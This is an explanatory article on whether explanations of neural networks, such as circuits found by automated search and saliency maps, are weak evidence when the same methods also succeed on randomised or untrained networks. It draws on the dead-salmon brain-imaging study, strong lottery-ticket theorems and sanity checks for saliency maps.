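# When explanations of neural networks are too easy to find, and what to test them against

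## Why would success in finding an explanation be weak evidence for it?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the multipliers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A training procedure starts them at random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good, after which they stay fixed. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. An engineer can read all of these numbers and still not know how the network arrives at its answers.

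Interpretability research tries to close that gap. Its mechanistic branch, surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks for explanations among the network's internal parts. An explanation may be a group of components that together produce a behaviour, or a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. Older methods mark the regions of an input that mattered most to the output. All these methods search a very large set of candidates for one that passes a test, and they nearly always find one. Finding an explanation is weak evidence for it if the same search would also find one in a network that had learned nothing.

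### How a circuit search works

A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its weights, units or connections are switched off, and a mask is the list of on and off choices that defines it. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers propose as the part of the model that carries out a given behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it, replacing each outside component's activation with zero, an average, or the value it takes on some other input. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then matches the full model's behaviour. Many researchers also want the reverse test, in which ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small and successful on both tests, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

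*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a network small enough to search by hand. It takes one number, x, and has three hidden units. The first and second each output x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The third passes x on unchanged. The network's output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, so the first two cancel and the output always equals x. Three units that can each be on or off give eight masks:

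| Units left on | Output for x from 0 to 1 | Output for negative x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| first | x | 0 |
| second | −x | 0 |
| third | x | x |
| first and second | 0 | 0 |
| first and third | 2x | x |
| second and third | 0 | x |
| all three | x | x |

Suppose a researcher tests only inputs between 0 and 1. Three of the eight masks then reproduce the network perfectly, but one of them, which keeps only the first unit, fails when x is negative. The result also depends on the search method. On these inputs, a search that starts from the whole network and tries to remove one unit at a time stops immediately, because removing any single unit makes the output wrong. It returns all three units, although the first or the third alone would reproduce the output. The paper uses this network to prove that some automatic searches can stop at a circuit that contains a smaller faithful one.

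Searches in language models follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with 18 or a larger number. To find the circuit behind this, their algorithm tests the model's edges, which are the connections that feed one component's output into another. It tests them one at a time, starting at the model's output and working back towards the input. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a similar sentence that favours no particular ending, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a preset threshold, it removes the edge permanently. At the end, 68 of about 32,000 edges remained, and researchers had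 already found all 68 by hand.

The algorithm tries each edge once. It cannot list all the alternatives, because there are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 edges out of 32,000. Researchers also have freedom in how they set up the search. According to Conmy and colleagues, they usually pick a dataset, a measure of success and a level of detail, run the search, and repeat with slightly different choices until the explanation satisfies them. These choices can decide the outcome. On two tiny models whose circuits were known in advance, the algorithm did poorly when it filled in activations from other inputs, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly when it filled in zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where these two kinds of ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons.

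### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. This type of scanner records a signal linked to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. For each voxel, standard software compares the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

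The comparison starts from the null hypothesis that the voxel does not respond to the photographs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Stark (2016) describes the null hypothesis as one possible explanation of the data, and the p-value as something that helps to assess that explanation. When the p-value is small, either the explanation is wrong or something unlikely happened.

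Unlikely things happen often when there are many chances for them. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001, so each voxel had one chance in a thousand of a false alarm. They tested 8,064 voxels, so about eight false alarms were expected. They got 16, including a cluster inside the dead salmon's brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because the software smooths the image, so false alarms come in groups, and the excess over eight is not evidence of brain activity.

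The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each voxel would have to reach a p-value of about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues applied two more refined corrections, and no voxel remained significant under either, even with a tolerated error rate of 25%. In the full article, published later under the same title, they found that 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without a correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

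The fish was also a null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed property but is otherwise as similar as possible. The scanner, photographs and software were those of an ordinary study, but the fish was not thinking. For neural networks, the obvious counterpart is a randomised network, which has the same architecture but redrawn or shuffled weights. The result of such a comparison depends greatly on how much the null model keeps the same. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes studies that test a new idea against a null model that leaves out well-known facts, so the new idea almost always wins. The article estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade.

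### The argument and its numbers

Applied to neural networks, the worry takes the form of an argument with three premises.

1. A network contains an enormous number of candidate explanations.
2. Enough candidates pass the usual test that a search will nearly always find one, whether or not the network has the claimed mechanism.
3. A result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the claim were false.

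It follows that finding a candidate that passes gives little support to the claim that the network has the mechanism.

The third premise is a common principle in the philosophy of statistics. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, calls a test of a claim severe when it would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Mayo also warns that dredging through data and testing many hypotheses lead people to announce effects that do not exist. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) states that there is no evidence for a claim if little has been done to rule out the ways it could be wrong.

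By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that a mechanism is present and uses a method that succeeds 95% of the time when it is present and 90% of the time when it is absent. The ratio is about 1.06, so success raises the researcher's confidence to 51%. If the method succeeds only 10% of the time when the mechanism is absent, the ratio is 9.5 and success raises that confidence to 90%.

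| Success rate, mechanism present | Success rate, mechanism absent | Belief before | Belief after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 51% |
| 95% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 51% |

The last row shows that even after the better method succeeds, a claim that was improbable to begin with has only about even odds of being true. With the weaker method, it would take about 41 independent successes to raise belief from 50% to 90%, and repeated runs on the same network with the same data are far from independent. A failure of the weaker method would be more informative than a success, since it would lower belief from 50% to 33%, but failures would occur in only 7.5% of cases.

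These percentages are invented for illustration. The deciding one is the success rate when the mechanism is absent, and measuring it requires running the method on networks that lack the mechanism, not just on the trained network. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed missing baselines, including comparisons with random activations, among the field's problems.

A search can succeed 90% of the time by luck even if the test is strict for any single candidate. If each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck, and the candidates are independent, then a search through 2,300 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes. This calculation is only an illustration, because real circuits overlap heavily and so are not independent, and a search that examines 32,000 edges one by one does not test all 10^210 combinations.

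The second premise is the one to dispute, because it does not follow from the first. Even a huge set of candidates may contain none that pass by chance if the test is hard enough. The expected number of chance passes is the number of candidates times the probability that each one passes by chance. With 10^210 candidates, a probability of 10^-50 gives about 10^160 accidental circuits, while a probability of 10^-500 gives practically none. The researchers who scanned the salmon knew their false-alarm rate per voxel because they had set it themselves. Circuit researchers have no such figure to start from, so the standard corrections used in brain imaging do not carry over. Theory and experiment have to establish whether the second premise holds, and the answer may well differ between methods.

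In GPT-2 Small, 68 edges reproduce a behaviour of the model under a stated kind of ablation. This is a measurement, and results on other networks cannot overturn it. The argument applies only to the further inference that training has built a mechanism for comparing numbers and that these edges are that mechanism.

### Two different complaints

Critics of interpretability often conflate two complaints. One is the false-alarm problem described above, that the method also succeeds on networks without the mechanism. Adebayo and colleagues raised it in 2018 about saliency maps, which show how much each part of an input mattered. These maps can look plausible even after the network's weights are randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar reports about other methods.

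The other complaint is that one trained network admits many explanations that pass equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour, a property statisticians call identifiability. They examined small networks on toy tasks, where a computer can check every candidate, and found that the criteria generally do not. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the question to language models. It uses the term non-uniqueness when two different circuits are both faithful within a set tolerance, and strong non-uniqueness when they also share few edges.

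Either problem can occur without the other. A saliency method that returns exactly one map per image produces no rivals, yet it may return nearly the same map for a randomised network. A trained network may also contain two mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, which is called overdetermination. A search that finds nothing in any randomised network can still return either mechanism. The three-unit network above has rivals of this kind on inputs from 0 to 1, where the first and third units are each enough and have nothing in common.

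The two complaints also weaken different claims. False alarms cast doubt on whether the network has any such mechanism, while rivals cast doubt on whether this circuit is the mechanism. If ten circuits are equally faithful, only one can be right and there is no reason to favour any of them, then each has at most a 10% chance of being right, even if we are certain that the network learned the task. A comparison with randomised networks can expose false alarms, but it cannot show which of two circuits is right when both are present in the network.

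## How can a network with random weights already contain subnetworks that solve a task?

The best-known support for the second premise, that a search will nearly always find a candidate that passes, comes from untrained networks. A mask keeps some weights and removes the rest, so a network with N weights has 2^N masks. If the network is large enough, some masks leave a subnetwork that performs a useful task, even though its weights still have their random starting values. Researchers have found such masks for recognising images and translating sentences, and have proved that they exist under fairly general conditions.

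### Lottery tickets

This work began with pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Pruned networks often perform well, but training an equally sparse network from scratch often fails. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published a way to train such sparse networks. They trained a full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values and trained those again. According to *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), the resulting networks performed as well as the full one with 95 to 99.5% of the weights deleted, and often better with 50 to 90% deleted. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values for them, the sparse network trained poorly.

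Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large random network contains small subnetworks whose starting values happen to make them well suited to training. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis. A ticket, in this original sense, is a subnetwork that still has to be trained before it can solve a task.

Zhou and colleagues skipped the second round of training and measured accuracy right after applying masks to the original random weights. Their first task was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which guessing gets 10% right. An untrained network scored about 10%, with or without a random mask. With a mask that kept the weights that training had made large, accuracy reached nearly 40%. When the mask also dropped weights whose sign had changed during training, accuracy rose to 80%.

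Those masks came from a trained network, so they could carry information about digits into the random one. Zhou and colleagues then searched for masks without using a trained network. They left the random weights unchanged and gave each one a probability of being kept. They adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly changes numbers in the direction that reduces the error. The table gives the best accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

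| Task and network | Mask taken from a trained network | Mask learned directly | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 37.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

In all of these best results for masks, the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random.

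### Larger networks and language

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with a search they called edge-popup, which gives each weight a score. For every batch of images, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, say the top 30%, and switches off the rest. It then calculates whether the input to each unit should rise or fall to reduce the error. A connection's score goes up if its signal pushes the receiving unit in that direction, and goes down otherwise. The algorithm also updates the scores of switched-off weights, so those weights can return later.

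They tried this on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard image network called ResNet-50. Ordinary training brings ResNet-50 to 76.1% accuracy. With 30% of its random weights left on and no weight training, it reached 61.7% when the weights were drawn from a bell curve and 68.6% when they had constant size and random sign. A wider version reached 73.3%, matching a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family. The masked subnetwork had slightly fewer weights than ResNet-34 (20.6 million against 21.8 million).

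The number of candidate subnetworks seems to matter in itself. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues widened the network while keeping the same number of weights in the subnetwork, and accuracy still rose. They also got their best results when they kept 30 to 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. The second result is weaker evidence, because a mask that keeps almost nothing or almost everything would do badly for other reasons too.

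A search can also succeed without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave every connection a few random values and used a similar search to choose one for each connection. With two values per connection, a network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST. With eight, a six-layer convolutional network outperformed its conventionally trained counterpart on CIFAR-10. These searches all adjust a very large number of small discrete choices together to reduce the error on a task.

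In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) looked for such subnetworks in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Instead of stacking different layers, they reused a single random layer with a different learned mask each time. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference on a scale up to 100. On a small German-to-English dataset, the masked network scored 29.45, compared with 34.66 for a fully trained transformer. On a larger English-to-German dataset, it scored 17.29, compared with 27.51. Doubling the width and adding embeddings (the tables of numbers that represent words inside the network) from a trained model raised the scores to 34.14 and 25.24. Ordinary training therefore supplied part of the solution in those last two results.

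Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used no masks at all. They froze the inside of a two-layer transformer at its random values and trained only the embeddings at the input and the matching table at the output. With 1,024 units per layer, these networks solved four tasks with 100% accuracy on test problems:

- addition modulo 199, where the count starts again from zero after 198;
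- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence;
- addition of ten-digit numbers;
- checking whether parentheses balance.

The parentheses task has a vocabulary of only four symbols. The network solved it even when the position embeddings were also random, which left about 8,200 trained parameters.

The random network had to be wide to do well on modular addition. With 16 units per layer it scored 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size scored 97.2%. On other tasks, even wider random networks did poorly compared with trained ones. When asked to memorise arbitrary pairings, a random transformer with 128 units per layer recalled 4.5% of them and a fully trained one recalled 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random network with 512 units per layer predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with 32.

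The successful networks contained structures that interpretability researchers have also found in trained models. For modular addition, the embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, and two diagnostic scores were consistent with the "Clock" algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. For the marker task, the attention patterns resembled those of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it. A researcher who saw only these patterns could easily conclude that training had shaped the layers that produce them.

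However, these networks do not contain a small hidden subnetwork. In the four solved tasks, the ten most variable units in any layer accounted for less than 5% of the variation in activity, while the ten most important directions, each a mixture of many units, accounted for 21 to 86%. Zhong and Andreas attribute the success to training, which finds embeddings that confine the signal to a few directions where the random layers already compute the right thing. The freedom to fit the task comes from choosing how to encode the input, so counting masks would miss it.

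### Why good masks exist

Ramanujan and colleagues offer the intuition that if there are enough random subnetworks, at least one will almost certainly perform well by chance. Like the earlier calculation with 2,300 candidates, this argument depends on treating the subnetworks as independent. They share weights, so a proof cannot rely on that assumption.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They show how to closely approximate any target network of a given size with bounded weights by removing parts of a larger random network. For each weight in the target, they find random units with nearly the same value and switch off the rest. Matching one weight to within an error ε takes about 1/ε random draws. Doing this for every weight requires a random network whose width grows as the fifth power of the target's width.

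Within months, two papers greatly reduced the surplus by adding random numbers together. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.30 and the random network has the values 0.82, −0.47, 0.65, −0.91 and 0.38. The closest single value, 0.38, is off by 0.08. But 0.82 − 0.91 + 0.38 equals 0.29, off by only 0.01. Computer scientists call the task of choosing numbers that add up to a given total the subset-sum problem.

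The number of subset sums grows very quickly as the set gets larger. Twenty numbers drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets. On average, about 2,300 of those subsets have sums within 0.005 of zero, and nearly as many have sums that close to any other target between −0.5 and 0.5. The next table shows the expected number of matches for a target of 0.30.

| Random numbers drawn | Possible subsets | Single numbers within 0.005 | Subset sums within 0.005 |
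|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05 | about 3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.10 | about 2,300 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 0.15 | about 1.9 million |

Without addition, it would take about 600 numbers to have a 95% chance of a match this close.

A large average does not guarantee a match in every draw, because the sums share numbers. If all 20 numbers were positive, no subset would come near −0.3. But George Lueker proved in 1998 that how many random numbers are needed to reach every target between −0.5 and 0.5, with high probability, grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues applied this result to neural networks in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020).

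In this construction, a hidden unit multiplies its input x by a random weight a, outputs zero if the result is negative, and multiplies the output by a second random weight b. When x and a are both positive, the unit contributes a·b·x. Several such units together contribute x times the sum of their products a·b, so the mask keeps units whose products add up to the target weight. A second group of units, with negative a, does the same for negative x. Each layer of the target network therefore requires two layers of the random network.

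The theorem covers target networks with l layers of width d, under limits on the size of the weights and inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network with 2l layers and a width on the order of d·log(d²l/min(ε, δ)) contains, for every such target, a subnetwork that approximates it to within ε. That network therefore contains subnetworks for every task these targets can perform, which could include both recognising digits and giving every digit the wrong label.

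Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently reached a similar logarithmic bound in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*. They build each weight from pieces of decreasing size, like the digits of a binary number, and draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero so that there are plenty of small pieces.

Pensia and colleagues also tested the construction on a network with 397,000 weights that they had trained to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST. They gave a solver about 21 random numbers for each weight, and after 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores it had built a version from subset sums with the same accuracy. The solver was given the trained weights it had to approximate, whereas the searches of Zhou and of Ramanujan used only labelled images.

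The same paper proves that nobody can do much better. To approximate every linear map on d inputs to within ε, a random network needs at least about d²·log(1/ε) weights, because there must be at least as many masks as there are noticeably different targets. The choice of mask therefore has to contain roughly as much information as the target's own weights would, so the knowledge of the task comes from that choice rather than from the random weights.

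### Attention and rounded weights

Until recently the theorems did not cover attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, and a separate weight matrix produces each kind of vector. Deleting weights cannot generally turn a random matrix into a chosen one, since each entry can only keep its value or become zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, got around this by using the fact that the query and key matrices affect the comparison only through their product. Each entry of the product is a sum of many terms, so the subset-sum argument applies again. The required dimension is again only a logarithmic factor larger than the input dimension. They extended the proof to whole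 transformers, but without the normalisation layers that real ones contain.

In their test on single attention mechanisms, the error fell roughly as 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden dimension, so about 12 extra dimensions halved it. They also ran edge-popup on randomly weighted GPT-2 architectures, using text from Wikipedia. When they multiplied the random query and key weights by about 2.8, as the theory suggested, the masked networks came closer to the performance of trained ones.

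Computers store weights with limited precision, and *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves a version of the result for that case. The random network's width has to grow in proportion to the target network's width times the number of bits per weight, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially.

These results concern whether good masks exist, not how to find the best one. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for every task. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of good masks as settled and finding them as the central problem. Gradient-based searches often succeed in practice, but a weaker search may miss masks that a theorem guarantees exist.

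### The freedom in a mask

A circuit is also a mask, usually over edges instead of single weights. Specifying a choice of k edges out of N takes log2(N choose k) bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. That is about 700 bits for the circuit of 68 edges out of about 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues recovered in GPT-2 Small, and about 7,200 bits for a circuit that keeps 1,150 of 32,500 edges.

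Suppose the test for such a circuit has 300 questions with two possible answers each, so a complete set of answers contains at most 300 bits. If every mask answered at random, each would have a 2^−300 chance of getting everything right, and about 2^6,900 of the 2^7,200 masks would pass by luck. The test would need about 7,200 questions to bring the expected number of lucky passes down to one, or about 13,500 if 90% correct were enough to pass.

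The first reason this calculation overstates the danger is that many masks produce the same behaviour. The three-unit network described earlier has eight masks (three bits), but on inputs from 0 to 1 they produce only four different outputs (two bits). In a large model, switching an edge on changes nothing if no active path leads from it to the output. Edges also enter circuits in groups. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that including a component is essentially the same as including all its outgoing edges. The 2^7,200 masks must therefore produce far fewer than 2^7,200 distinct behaviours, though nobody knows how many.

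Correlation between the questions, by contrast, makes an accidental pass more likely. If a test has 300 sentences built on one pattern, and the right answer is always the first name mentioned, a subnetwork that always picks the first name will pass the whole test. The test then amounts to far fewer than 300 bits.

Testing a subnetwork on new data can show that it has a real ability, but not whether that ability came from training the model or from choosing the mask. A mask whose answers were coin tosses that happened to fit the first 300 questions would get about 50 of another 100 right, with a 2^−100 chance of getting all 100. The masks found in random networks also worked on new data, so luck doesn't explain their success. In the ImageNet experiment, specifying which 30% of ResNet-50's 25 million weights to keep takes about 22 million bits, while the labels of the 1.28 million training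 photographs take about 13 million. The mask therefore had enough capacity to store every label. But stored labels would not help with unseen photographs, and the masked network classified 68.6% of those correctly, so the search had built a general classifier from random weights.

Coarse components leave much less freedom in choosing a subnetwork. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) treats each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads as a single unit. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model must name the right one of two people mentioned in a sentence. A set of heads had to score 0.9 to pass. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so the smallest circuit has three heads. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads, so specifying one set takes about 19 bits. A few dozen varied questions could in principle provide more information than that,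 and the test is hard to pass, since every smaller set failed.

Circuits made of coarser components are less specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks. With one search method on Google's Gemma-2 models, circuits made of whole components overlapped by between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped by at most 0.19, except for two closely related tasks.

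Malach and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect less from masks that remove whole neurons instead of individual weights. In a network with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is only as powerful as training the last layer on top of random features, and it cannot efficiently reproduce even a single ordinary neuron. The theorems that guarantee a copy of any target all use masks that can remove individual weights.

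### What follows for circuits in trained models

The results cast the most doubt on methods that learn a mask over individual weights by rewarding correct answers. Learning a mask is a form of training, and it can produce a working subnetwork even when the original weights contain no knowledge of the task. This holds for trained models too; Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted one base network to several tasks by learning masks. So a mask that makes a trained model perform a task doesn't prove that the unmasked model can perform it or, if it can, that it uses the same parts.

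Most circuit searches in language models differ from this in important ways. They look for circuits that reproduce the model's own outputs, whereas the masks on random networks were chosen to produce correct answers. A faithful circuit in a randomised network would reproduce meaningless outputs, and the theorems do not cover how easy that is. The circuits are also much sparser. The one in GPT-2 Small keeps 0.2% of the edges, while Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights on ImageNet. And an algorithm that tries each edge only once is a far weaker search method than gradient descent over millions of scores.

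The theorems show that a large enough set of fine-grained choices can contain a solution to almost any small task. This makes the second premise plausible for masks over weights but leaves it open for edges and attention heads. None of the theorems shows that the circuits reported in trained language models are accidents. Researchers can settle whether the premise holds for a particular method by running that method on randomised language models, as some have done.

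## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

The best-known comparisons with randomised networks concern saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, mattered to an output. A saliency method calculates a single map with a fixed formula instead of searching through candidate explanations. It can still produce a false positive, because people tend to trust a map that highlights something sensible, such as the bird in a photograph, and some methods highlight the bird even when the network has learned nothing.

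### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as that pixel gets brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −1, raising the first input by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 1, so the map is (3, −1), and it changes when the weights change.

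In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the input and usually looks noisy. Researchers have proposed many variants to improve it. In the table, S is the class score, x is the input, and x̄ is a neutral baseline such as a black image.

| Method | How it calculates the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x |
| Gradient times input | x · ∂S/∂x |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x̄) times the average of ∂S/∂x on the straight line from x̄ to x |
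| SmoothGrad | the average map over many noisy copies of x |
| GradCAM | activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, keeping only positive totals |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, with negative values set to zero at each step backwards |

In the example above, gradient times input gives (6, −5) for the input (2, 5), and the two entries add up to the output of 1. In any network, the entries of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the outputs for x and for x̄.

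Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary calculation works backwards from the class score and passes values only through units that were active. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative value, and produces much cleaner maps. Guided GradCAM multiplies one of these maps by a GradCAM map.

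### Removing what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

One test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and recalculates the saliency map for the same image. It does this for all the weights at once, for more and more layers from the output down to the input (17 steps in Inception v3), and for one layer with the others left intact. The cumulative version shows how quickly the map changes as the training is removed, and the single-layer version shows which layers the map depends on.

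Another test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, those maps cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels.

They compared maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations, which rank each map's pixels by importance and compare the rankings. One keeps the signs, and the other uses only absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, contrasts and patterns of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images against random noise, and all four measures stayed within 0.002 of zero.

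| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changes | map changes but still covers most of the digit |

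Guided GradCAM also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same architecture with completely random weights.

They also ran the photographs through an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a photograph would find the bird's outline convincing whether it came from a saliency map or the edge detector.

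The result for integrated gradients is disputed. When the maps kept their signs, their rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied in 2018 that it passes the test if one compares signed maps. Their argument is reasonable, since a pixel that counted for a class and now counts against it has reversed its meaning. But many published maps show only absolute values, so their readers would not notice the reversal.

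### Why some methods redraw the input

Methods that multiply by the input copy some of its structure into the map. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image remained recognisable. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, with a value of zero, roughly as in a picture of a digit. Two maps made with independent random gradients then have a rank correlation of about 0.98 in absolute values, because the black pixels rank last in both. If the signs are kept, the expected correlation is zero. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a modified version of gradient times input that no longer shows the digit's outline when the network is trained on randomised data.

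Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so it needs another explanation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation's map is approximately the input image. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image.

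For example, a patch with one bright pixel and one black pixel can be written as (1, 0). A random filter is active on this patch only if its first weight is positive, but its second weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaged over all active filters, the first weight is therefore positive and the second is close to zero, so the average reproduces the patch. Guided backpropagation computes roughly this average because it discards negative values and adds up the active filters with only positive coefficients. The ordinary gradient adds the same filters with coefficients of both signs, which cancel and leave only noise.

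Nie and colleagues calculate that only around a thousand filters, at most, are needed for an error below 0.1 when each filter covers three by three pixels in three colours. They also show that extra random layers barely change the result. They found a separate reason for doubt in a trained network, where guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map of a cat whichever class they used it to explain.

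Even the ordinary gradient can trace an image's edges in a very simple network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The map is flat in a uniform region because the same units are active around every pixel, but it changes at an edge, where the pattern of active units changes. The outline therefore comes from the image and the architecture.

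### Does the verdict depend on the images?

Most pictures of digits contain only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a correct map for a random network that merely responds to bright strokes could highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore argue that similar maps for the two networks don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the weights. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

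They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ:

- For half of the digit images, they deleted the bottom half, and the network had to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images. One network had to name the added shape and another the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the right answer. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

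Guided backpropagation passed in all three cases. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photographs. The ordinary gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld judged these differences by looking at example maps. This method had misled people before, but here Yona and Greenfeld knew which object the network had to use.

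This result doesn't contradict the theorem about image recovery, because that theorem concerns random weights. Nie and colleagues note that a trained network's filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate none of them and drop out of the map. It is therefore wrong to claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. But if trained and random networks give the same map of a bone X-ray, a doctor learns nothing from that map about what the network learned, even if the method works well on other pictures.

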